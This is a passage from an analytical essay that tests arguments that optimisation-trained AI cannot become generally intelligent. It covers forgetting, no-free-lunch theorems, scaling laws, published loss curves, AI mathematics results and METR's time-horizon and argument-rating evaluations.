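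Ibias has a similar theorem about overfitting, which means doing well on the training data but worse on new data of the same kind. The proof also relies on Theorem 1. But a model f(x) = w·x trained only on the example f(1) = 2 will also correctly give f(3) = 6, so overfitting is not inevitable either.

### Forgetting in practice

Forgetting is still a problem even though the theorems fail. Developers reduce it by mixing old examples into new training, restricting changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or adding new parts to the network. Ibias objects that all these methods only mitigate the problem, and he is right that it keeps coming back. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, a newer design that at first seemed to avoid forgetting, turned out to forget in a different way. But no method could prevent catastrophic forgetting under a definition that counts even the smallest change as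 catastrophic.

Language models also forget, though usually not so drastically. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human preferences in 2022, its scores on several standard language tests fell, but mixing in some of the original kind of training text greatly reduced the drop. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning damages old abilities less than training on example answers does, for a similar gain on the new task. A developer who adds one skill therefore has to check the others, but how much a model forgets depends on the training method.

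Ibias recommends methods that model the world instead of optimising. He tested one, called Unsupervised Cognition, on two sets of medical data. It scored 95.32% on breast cancer, and that score did not change after it learned to predict diabetes with 69.70% accuracy. The method keeps separate representations for the two tasks, so learning one does not affect the other. Using a separate neural network for each task would also prevent the second task from affecting the first.

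He accepts that a set of connected networks, each with one task, could also avoid forgetting. But such a set is also a weighted mapping, with the combined weights of all its members, so Theorem 3 should rule this out. His example is JEPA, a design in which a network predicts an internal representation of one part of its data from another part. JEPA is itself trained by minimising a loss, and the version he cites trains a single shared network on two objectives at once.

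People would fail his definition as well. Many children say "went" correctly, switch to "goed" after they learn the rule for regular verbs, and later return to "went". New examples have changed an old answer, which is enough to fail. If Ibias returned to the original idea of a drastic loss, most human learning would pass, but he would then need to prove that optimisers must forget drastically, and his theorems do not measure how much a system forgets.

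### No free lunch

Some people cite the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that a general-purpose learner is impossible. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready proved that an algorithm that does better than average on one class of problems must do worse on another. The plainest version, from their earlier *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, is that all search algorithms perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible objectives.

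Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, gives the version for learning from examples. It assumes a discrete set of inputs and a labelling y that marks each input 0 or 1, and it gives every possible labelling equal weight. Then, for any two learning algorithms A and B,

Σ E[error of A | y] = Σ E[error of B | y]

where the sums run over all labellings, E stands for the expected value, and the errors are those on inputs the learner has not seen.

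Suppose a bus is either late or on time on each of four days, and a learner sees the first three days and predicts the fourth. There are 16 possible records. Each of the eight possible three-day sequences appears in two of them, one where the fourth bus is late and one where it is on time. After three late buses, predicting another late one is therefore no better than predicting an on-time one, and any rule for predicting the fourth day is right in exactly eight of the 16 records.

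This result depends on giving all 16 records equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the past gives no information about the future. Over 30 days there are more than a billion possible records, and nearly all look like the results of coin tosses. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) expresses this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. Because there are so few short programs, fewer than one in 1,000 records of a given length can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the record. Real-world data are this simple far more often.

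Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks favour simplicity, and show that networks designed for one field, such as vision, can compress data from apparently unrelated fields, which is evidence that one learner can suit many subjects. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some algorithms beat others on average when simpler problems are given more weight, although no computer could run its ideal algorithms exactly.

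Even some sceptics about current AI do not treat the theorem as an obstacle. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, deny that OpenAI's o3 is general AI, but they note that intelligence is useful only in worlds with regularities, so it needs to work only in those worlds. They add that a learner must make assumptions about those regularities, and that stronger assumptions speed up learning when they are correct but do more damage when they are wrong.

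The theorem covers every learner, including the human brain. Averaged over all possible worlds, an experienced weather forecaster does no better than someone tossing a coin. The theorem therefore cannot show that optimisation is any worse than the way people learn.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that making human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast as situations become more complex that nobody could supply them. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so their claim does not depend on the mind being more than a computer.

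They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw error-free examples of situations and of how people behave in them. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Each situation s is a string of up to n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, such that

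Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of choosing behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If people might respond in 5 of 100 possible ways, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

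The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. A solver receives pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem guarantees that one of these is true.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it several times on these pairs and test the resulting programs on new pairs. If any program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist. If none did, she could conclude that one probably doesn't exist. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so her fast method cannot exist.

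Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof runs it on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble human behaviour. The argument works only if her method must succeed on any data that a computer can generate efficiently, and the paper's appendix does require this. The theorem then means that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

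The same proof would show that nobody can train a network to label the photographs in the ImageNet collection, although networks do this successfully. It would even rule out learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Ingenia's task must be easier than the real one because her conditions are so favourable. But she must also cope with arbitrary data, which makes her task harder in another way, since human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A chess player's moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

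To repair the proof, somebody would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and an argument that no fast method can learn it, even one with a helpful inductive bias (a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others). A few unlearnable cases would not be enough, because some behaviour is unpredictable to people too. For example, neither a machine nor a person's friends can learn to predict the messages she encrypts with a secret random key. Guerzhoy claims only that it is still an open question whether human behaviour is learnable.

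Ingenia may use any method, so the theorem is not specifically about optimisation. If it applied to human behaviour, it would also cast doubt on the idea that children learn to behave like the people around them. A defender could answer that evolution has prepared children's brains for the task, but this preparation is an inductive bias, and the proof does not rule out building one into a machine.

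Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) makes a related argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced people who can talk. If producing such beings is an intractable problem, then either the Earth was extraordinarily lucky or problems of this kind have fast solutions, which most computer scientists doubt. This counts against the broader claim, in the abstract of the paper that presents the theorem, that creating human-level cognition is intractable in itself. It does not refute the theorem, because evolution did not work by copying samples of human behaviour.

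### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend an argument from their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reviews the book and sets out its reasoning in detail. In brief:

1. To build a machine as intelligent as a person, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how the human brain behaves.
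2. The brain is a complex system, whose behaviour depends on its history, its surroundings and the interactions of its parts.
3. Adequate mathematical models of complex systems are impossible.
4. So general AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith base the third step on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. After two rounds, a player who started with £100 is equally likely to have £225, £90, £90 or £36. The average is £110.25, but three of the four results are losses. Over many rounds, the average keeps growing while almost every player's money shrinks towards zero.

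The usual guarantee that a machine learning model with a low training error will do well on new data assumes that both sets of data come from the same distribution. They argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the new data will always come from a different distribution and the guarantee will never apply.

However, the lack of a guarantee does not prove that a model will fail. The gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn. Its odds and multipliers never change, so a model trained on past rounds could predict the next one as well as anybody can. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But then their argument depends on how irregular those systems are, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish.

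Rapaport's main objection is that "impossible" has two meanings in the book. It could mean that nobody now knows how to model complex systems, or that no method of doing so could ever exist. The book's evidence supports the first claim, but its conclusion needs the second. Its example of a mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, where it has been proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The book offers no such proof about the brain. It appeals instead to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to show that future mathematics will not help.

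He also rejects the first step, because a machine could perform within the range of human ability without reproducing a brain. The book holds self-driving cars to the standard of reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers do not meet either. People act on partial models of the world, and anyone who tried to take everything into account would never act. He compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

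Landgrebe and Smith do give good reasons why two arguments for general AI fail to prove that it is achievable in practice. The first appeals to a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. They point out that this does not show that training will find the right weights. The second argument is that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, because the brain is a physical system. They reply that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure.

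They avoid ruling out human intelligence by saying that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. As materialists, they accept that a purely physical system can do this. They explain the difference by saying that a computer has to run a mathematical model and a brain does not. That objection would apply to every computer program, including one that people wrote entirely by hand, so it isn't specific to optimisation. It also doesn't explain why a computer would need more than an approximate model when people manage with approximate knowledge.

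Landgrebe and Smith's one testable prediction is that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training material. GPT-5.4's results on letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet count against this, since those exact puzzles are unlikely to have been in the model's training text. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the puzzles still follow familiar patterns, but so do most of the new situations that people handle well.

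## The case from scaling and general-purpose training

Defenders of deep learning need evidence that it can produce general AI, because a failed proof of impossibility does not show that it can. They argue that training on one simple objective gives a model many abilities that the objective does not specify. This counts against premise 1 of the critics' argument, if that premise means that a model can master only tasks that have their own training objective. They also argue that models keep improving as developers find better methods and use more computing power, which counts against premise 3, that most of the gains have already come.

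### Learning a task from the prompt

Given the text "apple blue, hammer red, pear blue, saw red, plum", a capable language model will continue with "blue", because the list pairs fruit with blue and tools with red. The model inferred this rule from the four examples in its prompt, without having been trained on it. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In-context learning does not change the model's parameters, θ. The model calculates a probability p_θ(word | prompt) for each possible next word, using the same θ for every prompt. Examples in the prompt affect the answer only because they are part of the input, so a new conversation starts without them unless somebody puts them into the new prompt.

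Next-word prediction encourages learning from examples, even though the loss has no term for it, because so much text sets up a pattern and then continues it. Suppose a web page sorts 100 items into blue and red. A model that uses only the fact that the colours are equally common gives the right one a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693 on those words. A model that infers the rule and gives the right colour a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.051. Because this lowers the loss, gradient descent favours parameters that let a model learn from a page while processing it.

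Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described one mechanism behind this in 2022. Some parts of a network, which they called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it there. If "Mrs Okonkwo" appears in the first paragraph of a story, an induction head makes "Okonkwo" more likely after the next "Mrs".

In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. His example was "schmister", a made-up word for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. People who hear the definition can immediately tell whether they have any schmisters. Two years later, OpenAI researchers gave their new model, GPT-3, definitions of invented words and asked it to use them in sentences, which it did competently. The ability came from training a much larger network to predict the next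 word, without adding a component for definitions.

Roitblat could reply that sisters and ages are familiar from the training text, so the model only recombines patterns it already has. But people also need to know what a sister is before they can learn what a schmister is. GPT-5.4's success with letter puzzles is harder to explain this way, because the model had to use a scrambled alphabet.

In-context learning refutes the strong reading of premise 1, because the tasks people set in prompts have no training objective of their own. This doesn't show that a model can learn to do anything, since training pushes it towards an ability only if that ability helps to predict some of the training text or earn some of the rewards.

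### Trained by optimisation, or optimising when used

Engineers can use optimisation to find the best shape for an aircraft wing, but the wing does not optimise anything in flight. Similarly, a network that labels photographs is produced by optimisation, but it labels a new photograph through a fixed series of calculations, with no search among options. A traditional chess program is written by hand, but it searches for the best-scoring move whenever it plays. AlphaGo used optimisation in both ways, to train its networks and to search for good moves during a game.

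The argument based on Gadamer's account of reading leaves out this difference. A trained language model need not search for the best answer when it writes. It calculates probabilities for the next word, selects a word and repeats the process. The selection is often random, weighted by those probabilities, so the model may not produce the reply to which it gives the highest probability.

Models can also optimise while in use, sometimes for an objective in the prompt. A reasoning model may try several approaches to a problem and keep the one that works best. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues reported in 2023 that small networks trained on many line-fitting problems had learned to process the examples in a prompt much as gradient descent would. The prompt supplied the points to fit, and the networks' parameters stayed fixed. These were artificial problems, and the result doesn't establish that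 large language models learn from prompts in the same way.

The statement that deep learning "only optimises" is therefore true of training but often false of the finished model.

### Richards and Byrnes on generality

In a 2022 podcast interview, the neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards argued that no single system could do everything people might want (quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards*, 2022). He started from the no-free-lunch theorem but accepted that it covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody cares about, so he relied on intuition for the tasks people do care about. He thought a system could be as general as a person, and perhaps somewhat more so, but he didn't expect one system ever to predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit.

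Byrnes replied by asking whether one system could build a system for folding proteins and another for managing traffic, rather than do both tasks itself. He imagined giving the young mathematician John von Neumann the scientific literature, plenty of computers, a laboratory and 30 years. Von Neumann might well succeed at either project. Knowing how to fold proteins doesn't help with managing traffic, but working out what kind of system each problem needs, and then building it, takes similar skills.

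Byrnes uses "general" to mean "not specific", as in "Boston generally has nice weather", rather than "universal". He would still count an AI that was bad at writing advertisements as general if it could train another AI to write them. Richards had considered a similar case, noting that a society is good at many things because its members specialise, and wondered how far anyone would call that a general AI. Byrnes would call it a general AI without hesitation, so they disagree partly about what counts as a single system.

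The remaining disagreement is about whether there is a common skill of solving unfamiliar problems. Today's models give Byrnes's view some support, since they can write and run programs, and AI agents have devised training methods for other models. But building new systems this way works best when the builder can tell whether the result works well. A laboratory can measure the shape of a protein, but someone building a system for talking about somebody's grandmother still needs a way to recognise a good conversation. Byrnes's reply answers the objection from specialisation, but the builder would still need a way to specify good performance.

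According to Byrnes, Richards firmly believes that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns by adjusting its parameters to minimise one or more loss functions. Byrnes agrees, and thinks that well over 90% of the human brain by volume runs learning algorithms of some kind. If they are right about the cortex, people owe much of their general intelligence to optimisation, and any argument that optimisation cannot produce general intelligence must be wrong. Their view of the cortex is still a hypothesis, however, and Byrnes accepts that the brain cannot be using backpropagation, the standard method of calculating slopes in a neural network.

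Byrnes also warns that what a learning algorithm learns depends heavily on its objective. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, but with a different reward it would have learned suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. He expects that a machine with a brain-like learning algorithm but different loss functions would not share human inclinations such as friendship or loyalty. It might solve a very wide range of problems and still make choices about people's lives that most people would reject.

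### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how a language model's loss depends on computing power, the amount of training text and the number of parameters. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces their graphs, in which the loss falls as a power law in all three. For computing power C, the law is

L(C) = (C₀/C)^α

where C₀ and α are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. They found that α was about 0.05 when they chose the size of the model efficiently. Doubling the computing power multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so a loss of 3.00 falls to 2.90. To halve the loss, a developer would need 2²⁰ times as much computing power, which is about a million times as much.

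The law implies diminishing returns, since each further 3.4% cut in loss requires another doubling of compute. Critics can reasonably point out how expensive this becomes, but the curve has no point at which improvement suddenly stops. Later versions of the law add a constant for the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove.

A small fall in the average loss can also hide a large gain in ability. Suppose one word in a thousand is predictable only to a reader who has followed a difficult proof. If a model raises the probability it assigns to those words from 0.01 to 0.9, its average loss falls by (4.605 − 0.105)/1,000, or 0.0045. A researcher looking at the average might not notice that the model has learned to follow the proof.

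For the same reason, a scaling law can forecast a model's loss without forecasting what the model will be able to do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Defenders of scaling can say that lower losses have so far come with new abilities, but they can't use the law to show that any particular ability, such as judging which of two duties matters more, will appear.

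### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers usually work as if computing power were fixed, in which case one of the few ways to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. But computing keeps getting cheaper. Over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more of it becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

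The lesson challenges Roitblat's idea of anthropogenic debt. If Sutton is right, the human contribution should shrink as general methods take over more of the work. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that the lesson has held up for decades but asks how wide a range of problems it covers. This is a good question because Sutton's examples all have a clear measure of success. A player wins or loses a game, and a transcript either matches what somebody said or doesn't. These examples are weak evidence about problems where people disagree over what counts as success.

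Computing power explains only part of recent progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates the effects of better training text from those of better model designs. Patel and Han took a public collection of text and a public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small language models on different combinations. Improvements in the text made training 12.0 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the recipe. Much of the better text came from new ways to extract, select and filter it. The experiments used relatively easy tests and far less computing power than leading companies use, so the proportions could differ for the largest models.

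Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his Bitter Lesson. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate people rather than learn from their own experience of pursuing goals. Someone can accept the Bitter Lesson and still expect a different kind of optimisation to replace next-word prediction.

### Earlier forecasts of a wall

Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and said he had anticipated this in 2012. He had good evidence about the systems of the time. For example, he cited tests in which adding a misleading sentence to a passage reduced sixteen models' average accuracy on questions about it from 75% to 36%. Chollet had written in December 2017 that deep learning had already reached diminishing returns on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech.

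Neither of them was describing a limit on what neural networks can express. Marcus wrote that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. He objected that real data are always finite, so a system has to cope with cases unlike those it has seen, which deep learning did badly.

Deep learning in general has not hit the wall that Marcus forecast. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. But Marcus gave no date for the wall, and he described several of the weaknesses as true of deep learning "thus far". His recommendation to supplement deep learning with other techniques has held up better than his forecast. Current systems run programs, search for information and use proof-checkers, although a neural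 network still controls how they use these tools.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made a narrower forecast at a machine learning conference in December 2024. He said that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would end in its existing form because computing power was growing while there was only one internet to train on. He expected progress to continue by other routes, such as synthetic data and more computation when models answer questions. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. He doubted that models a hundred times larger would transform everything, and said that models generalise much worse than people.

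OpenAI's figures support Sutskever's observation. As Don't Worry About the Vase points out, GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same pretraining loss. Yet it scored 153 on Epoch's index, 27 points higher than GPT-4. OpenAI had made little progress on predicting text, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had made its models much more capable.

Then the loss started to fall quickly too. This contradicts the idea that pretraining was finished, but it is compatible with Sutskever's claim that progress would depend on research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Better methods had contributed more to the improvement than greater size. Neither fact shows whether Sutskever is right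 that models generalise worse than people.

### What the losses show, and what they miss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses because he wants AI companies to use such figures in shared safety limits. overfeed.news's *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists average losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) each model gave to the token that came next was 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

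Cotra and Denain dated the sevenfold acceleration in these losses to February 2026. If computing power grew steadily, a simple scaling law would not predict such a sharp change. One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research took effect at once.

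If gw is right, the recent rate is partly catching up. The loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 in roughly three and a half years, an average of about 0.04 a year. That is about twice the slow rate before 2026 and a quarter of the fast rate since. Extending the steep part of the line far into the future would be a mistake, but the loss is still falling on either explanation.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured the loss, and OpenAI accepts that its sample of text was small. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) has since reported Anthropic's losses, which also fall over time. The companies used different text and units, so their figures are not directly comparable, but Anthropic's curve makes it unlikely that the overall improvement is an accident of OpenAI's sample.

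Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that loss alone is a poor measure of progress. His best-known example is that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a comparison that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, repeats. The figures have two origins. OpenAI measured the losses, and Anthropic calculated the scores with its own version of Epoch's index. Epoch's public scores, in the last column, are close to Anthropic's:

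| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. Faisal reports the same pattern among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss suggests a minimum level of ability but no maximum.

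Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which the pretraining loss doesn't measure. Someone who watched only the loss from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI's method was nearly exhausted, even though its models improved a great deal in that period. To establish premise 3, a critic would have to show that every available objective and training method is nearing its limits, and so far developers have moved from one to another.

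These gains have been uneven. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. But it found that progress continued at a steady pace on WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks. If so, the fastest gains came on tasks where developers had a reward to train on and a reason to use it.

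In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their pace only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. He suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If he is right, the new training method gave each company a single increase in its rate of progress, not a continuing acceleration.

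### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest evidence that deep learning has not reached the limits of optimisation comes from mathematics. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open problems. The results range from algebra and number theory to logic and topology, and took an average of about three hours of computing each. OpenAI's models had already solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

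An open problem in mathematics is a checkable task rather than an open-ended one. Nobody knows the answer in advance, but mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and they or a computer can check one step by step. The 2026 results therefore refute the claim that deep learning has used up its gains on checkable tasks. They are also hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can only paraphrase its training text, because no text contained these proofs. Critics can still say that the models combined known methods, but human mathematicians usually do that too.

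The results do not show that deep learning can handle tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. A proof-checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of whether the theorem was worth proving or whether a reader will learn anything from it. A few people's early impressions, which are not measurements, suggest that these qualities did not improve as quickly as correctness. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz called OpenAI's papers "so horribly written" that nobody could read them without help from AI, though she also thought people had a lot to learn from them. OpenAI's own advisory group of mathematicians described the release as the beginning of the process of human understanding.

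Weinberg, a philosopher, asks whether the same could happen to philosophy. Some philosophical questions have answers, he argues, and there are many of them, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgement. This is his reply to philosophers who might feel safe because they think philosophical problems have no solutions. Philosophers mostly offer conditional solutions, showing what follows if certain assumptions are true, and he expects AI to become very good at working these out.

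That would leave the choice of assumptions. Suppose a model proved that a certain theory of fairness requires the head teacher to help the most frequently absent pupils first. The proof would show that she can't consistently keep the theory and reject the conclusion. She would still have to choose between accepting the conclusion and rejecting the theory because it gives too little weight to everyone else.

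In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel asks what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggests that models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but never generalise far enough beyond that. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, adds that models still have worse judgement than people in some areas and often can't check their own work well enough. He says a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive, because the parts the model does badly still hold up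 the work.

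## How AI now performs on tasks without an answer key

Schulman's point about judgement is hard to test because testers must decide what good judgement looks like before they can score it. The best-known measure of AI progress mostly avoids this difficulty by using software tasks with clear results. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures on 20 November 2026 and added tests that rely more on judgement.

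### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR records how long people take over a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model completes half of all four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A model with a four-hour horizon is therefore unreliable on four-hour tasks.

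METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used 228 tasks and found that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the November update puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

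### Designing a test

In one of METR's new tasks, models design AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal both report that the researchers judged none of the designs useful. They also report that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if the bar is lower than what METR would need to use a design, but neither report defines the bar.

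The task bears on the critics' argument because designing an evaluation means choosing an objective. Suppose METR wants to know whether a model can manage a research project. The designer has to decide what counts as good management, find a way to measure it, and anticipate how a poor manager could still score well. Rittel and Webber thought this kind of work was the wicked part of a planning problem. Models are now excellent at pursuing a stated objective but still poor at defining one that METR's researchers would accept.

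METR (2026) saw a similar weakness in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried before had solved, but on a separate, more open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR (2026) found that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 improved substantially on Claude Fable 5.1, but claimed this only for verifiable tasks. Much of the evidence came from a contest to train a small language model quickly, where the result is a number.

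### Rating arguments about contested questions

METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. The main benchmark of this kind is Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), from the nonprofit Redwood Research. METR (2026) had already used LMCA as one of five tests of Opus 5.5.

In LMCA, a model reads a short text that defends a philosophical position, then an argument against it, and rates the argument without having to decide which side is right. The position might be that a doctor should always save the greatest number of lives. One objection is that this would allow a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Another is that the text exaggerates how many people need organs. People who disagree about the position could still agree that the first objection is better, because it attacks the central claim.

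In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), experts rate each objection overall and for centrality, strength, correctness, clarity, irrelevant material ("dead weight") and focus on a single issue. The current version has 560 positions, 1,461 objections and 2,140 expert ratings.

Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Suppose an expert rates four objections 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A model that swaps the middle two ratings scores 80. A model that rates the four 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 scores 100, even though it is far too generous to the weakest, because correlation depends on the relative spacing of the ratings and not on how lenient they are overall.

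*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a different measure, a weighted sum of the differences between a model's ratings and the expert's. The overall rating has a weight of 0.5. If the expert rates an objection's clarity at 0.5 or higher, centrality multiplied by strength has a weight of 0.2, clarity and correctness have 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue have 0.05 each. If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, clarity gets all of the remaining 0.5. This measure would penalise the generous model, whose overall ratings are wrong by 0.15 on average.

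Even a perfect judge would score below 100 on the correlation, because the experts' ratings contain some error. Suppose each rating is the argument's true quality plus an independent error, and two experts' ratings correlate at 0.72. A judge who knew every argument's true quality would then have a correlation of √0.72, or about 0.85, with either expert. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical ceiling at about 85.

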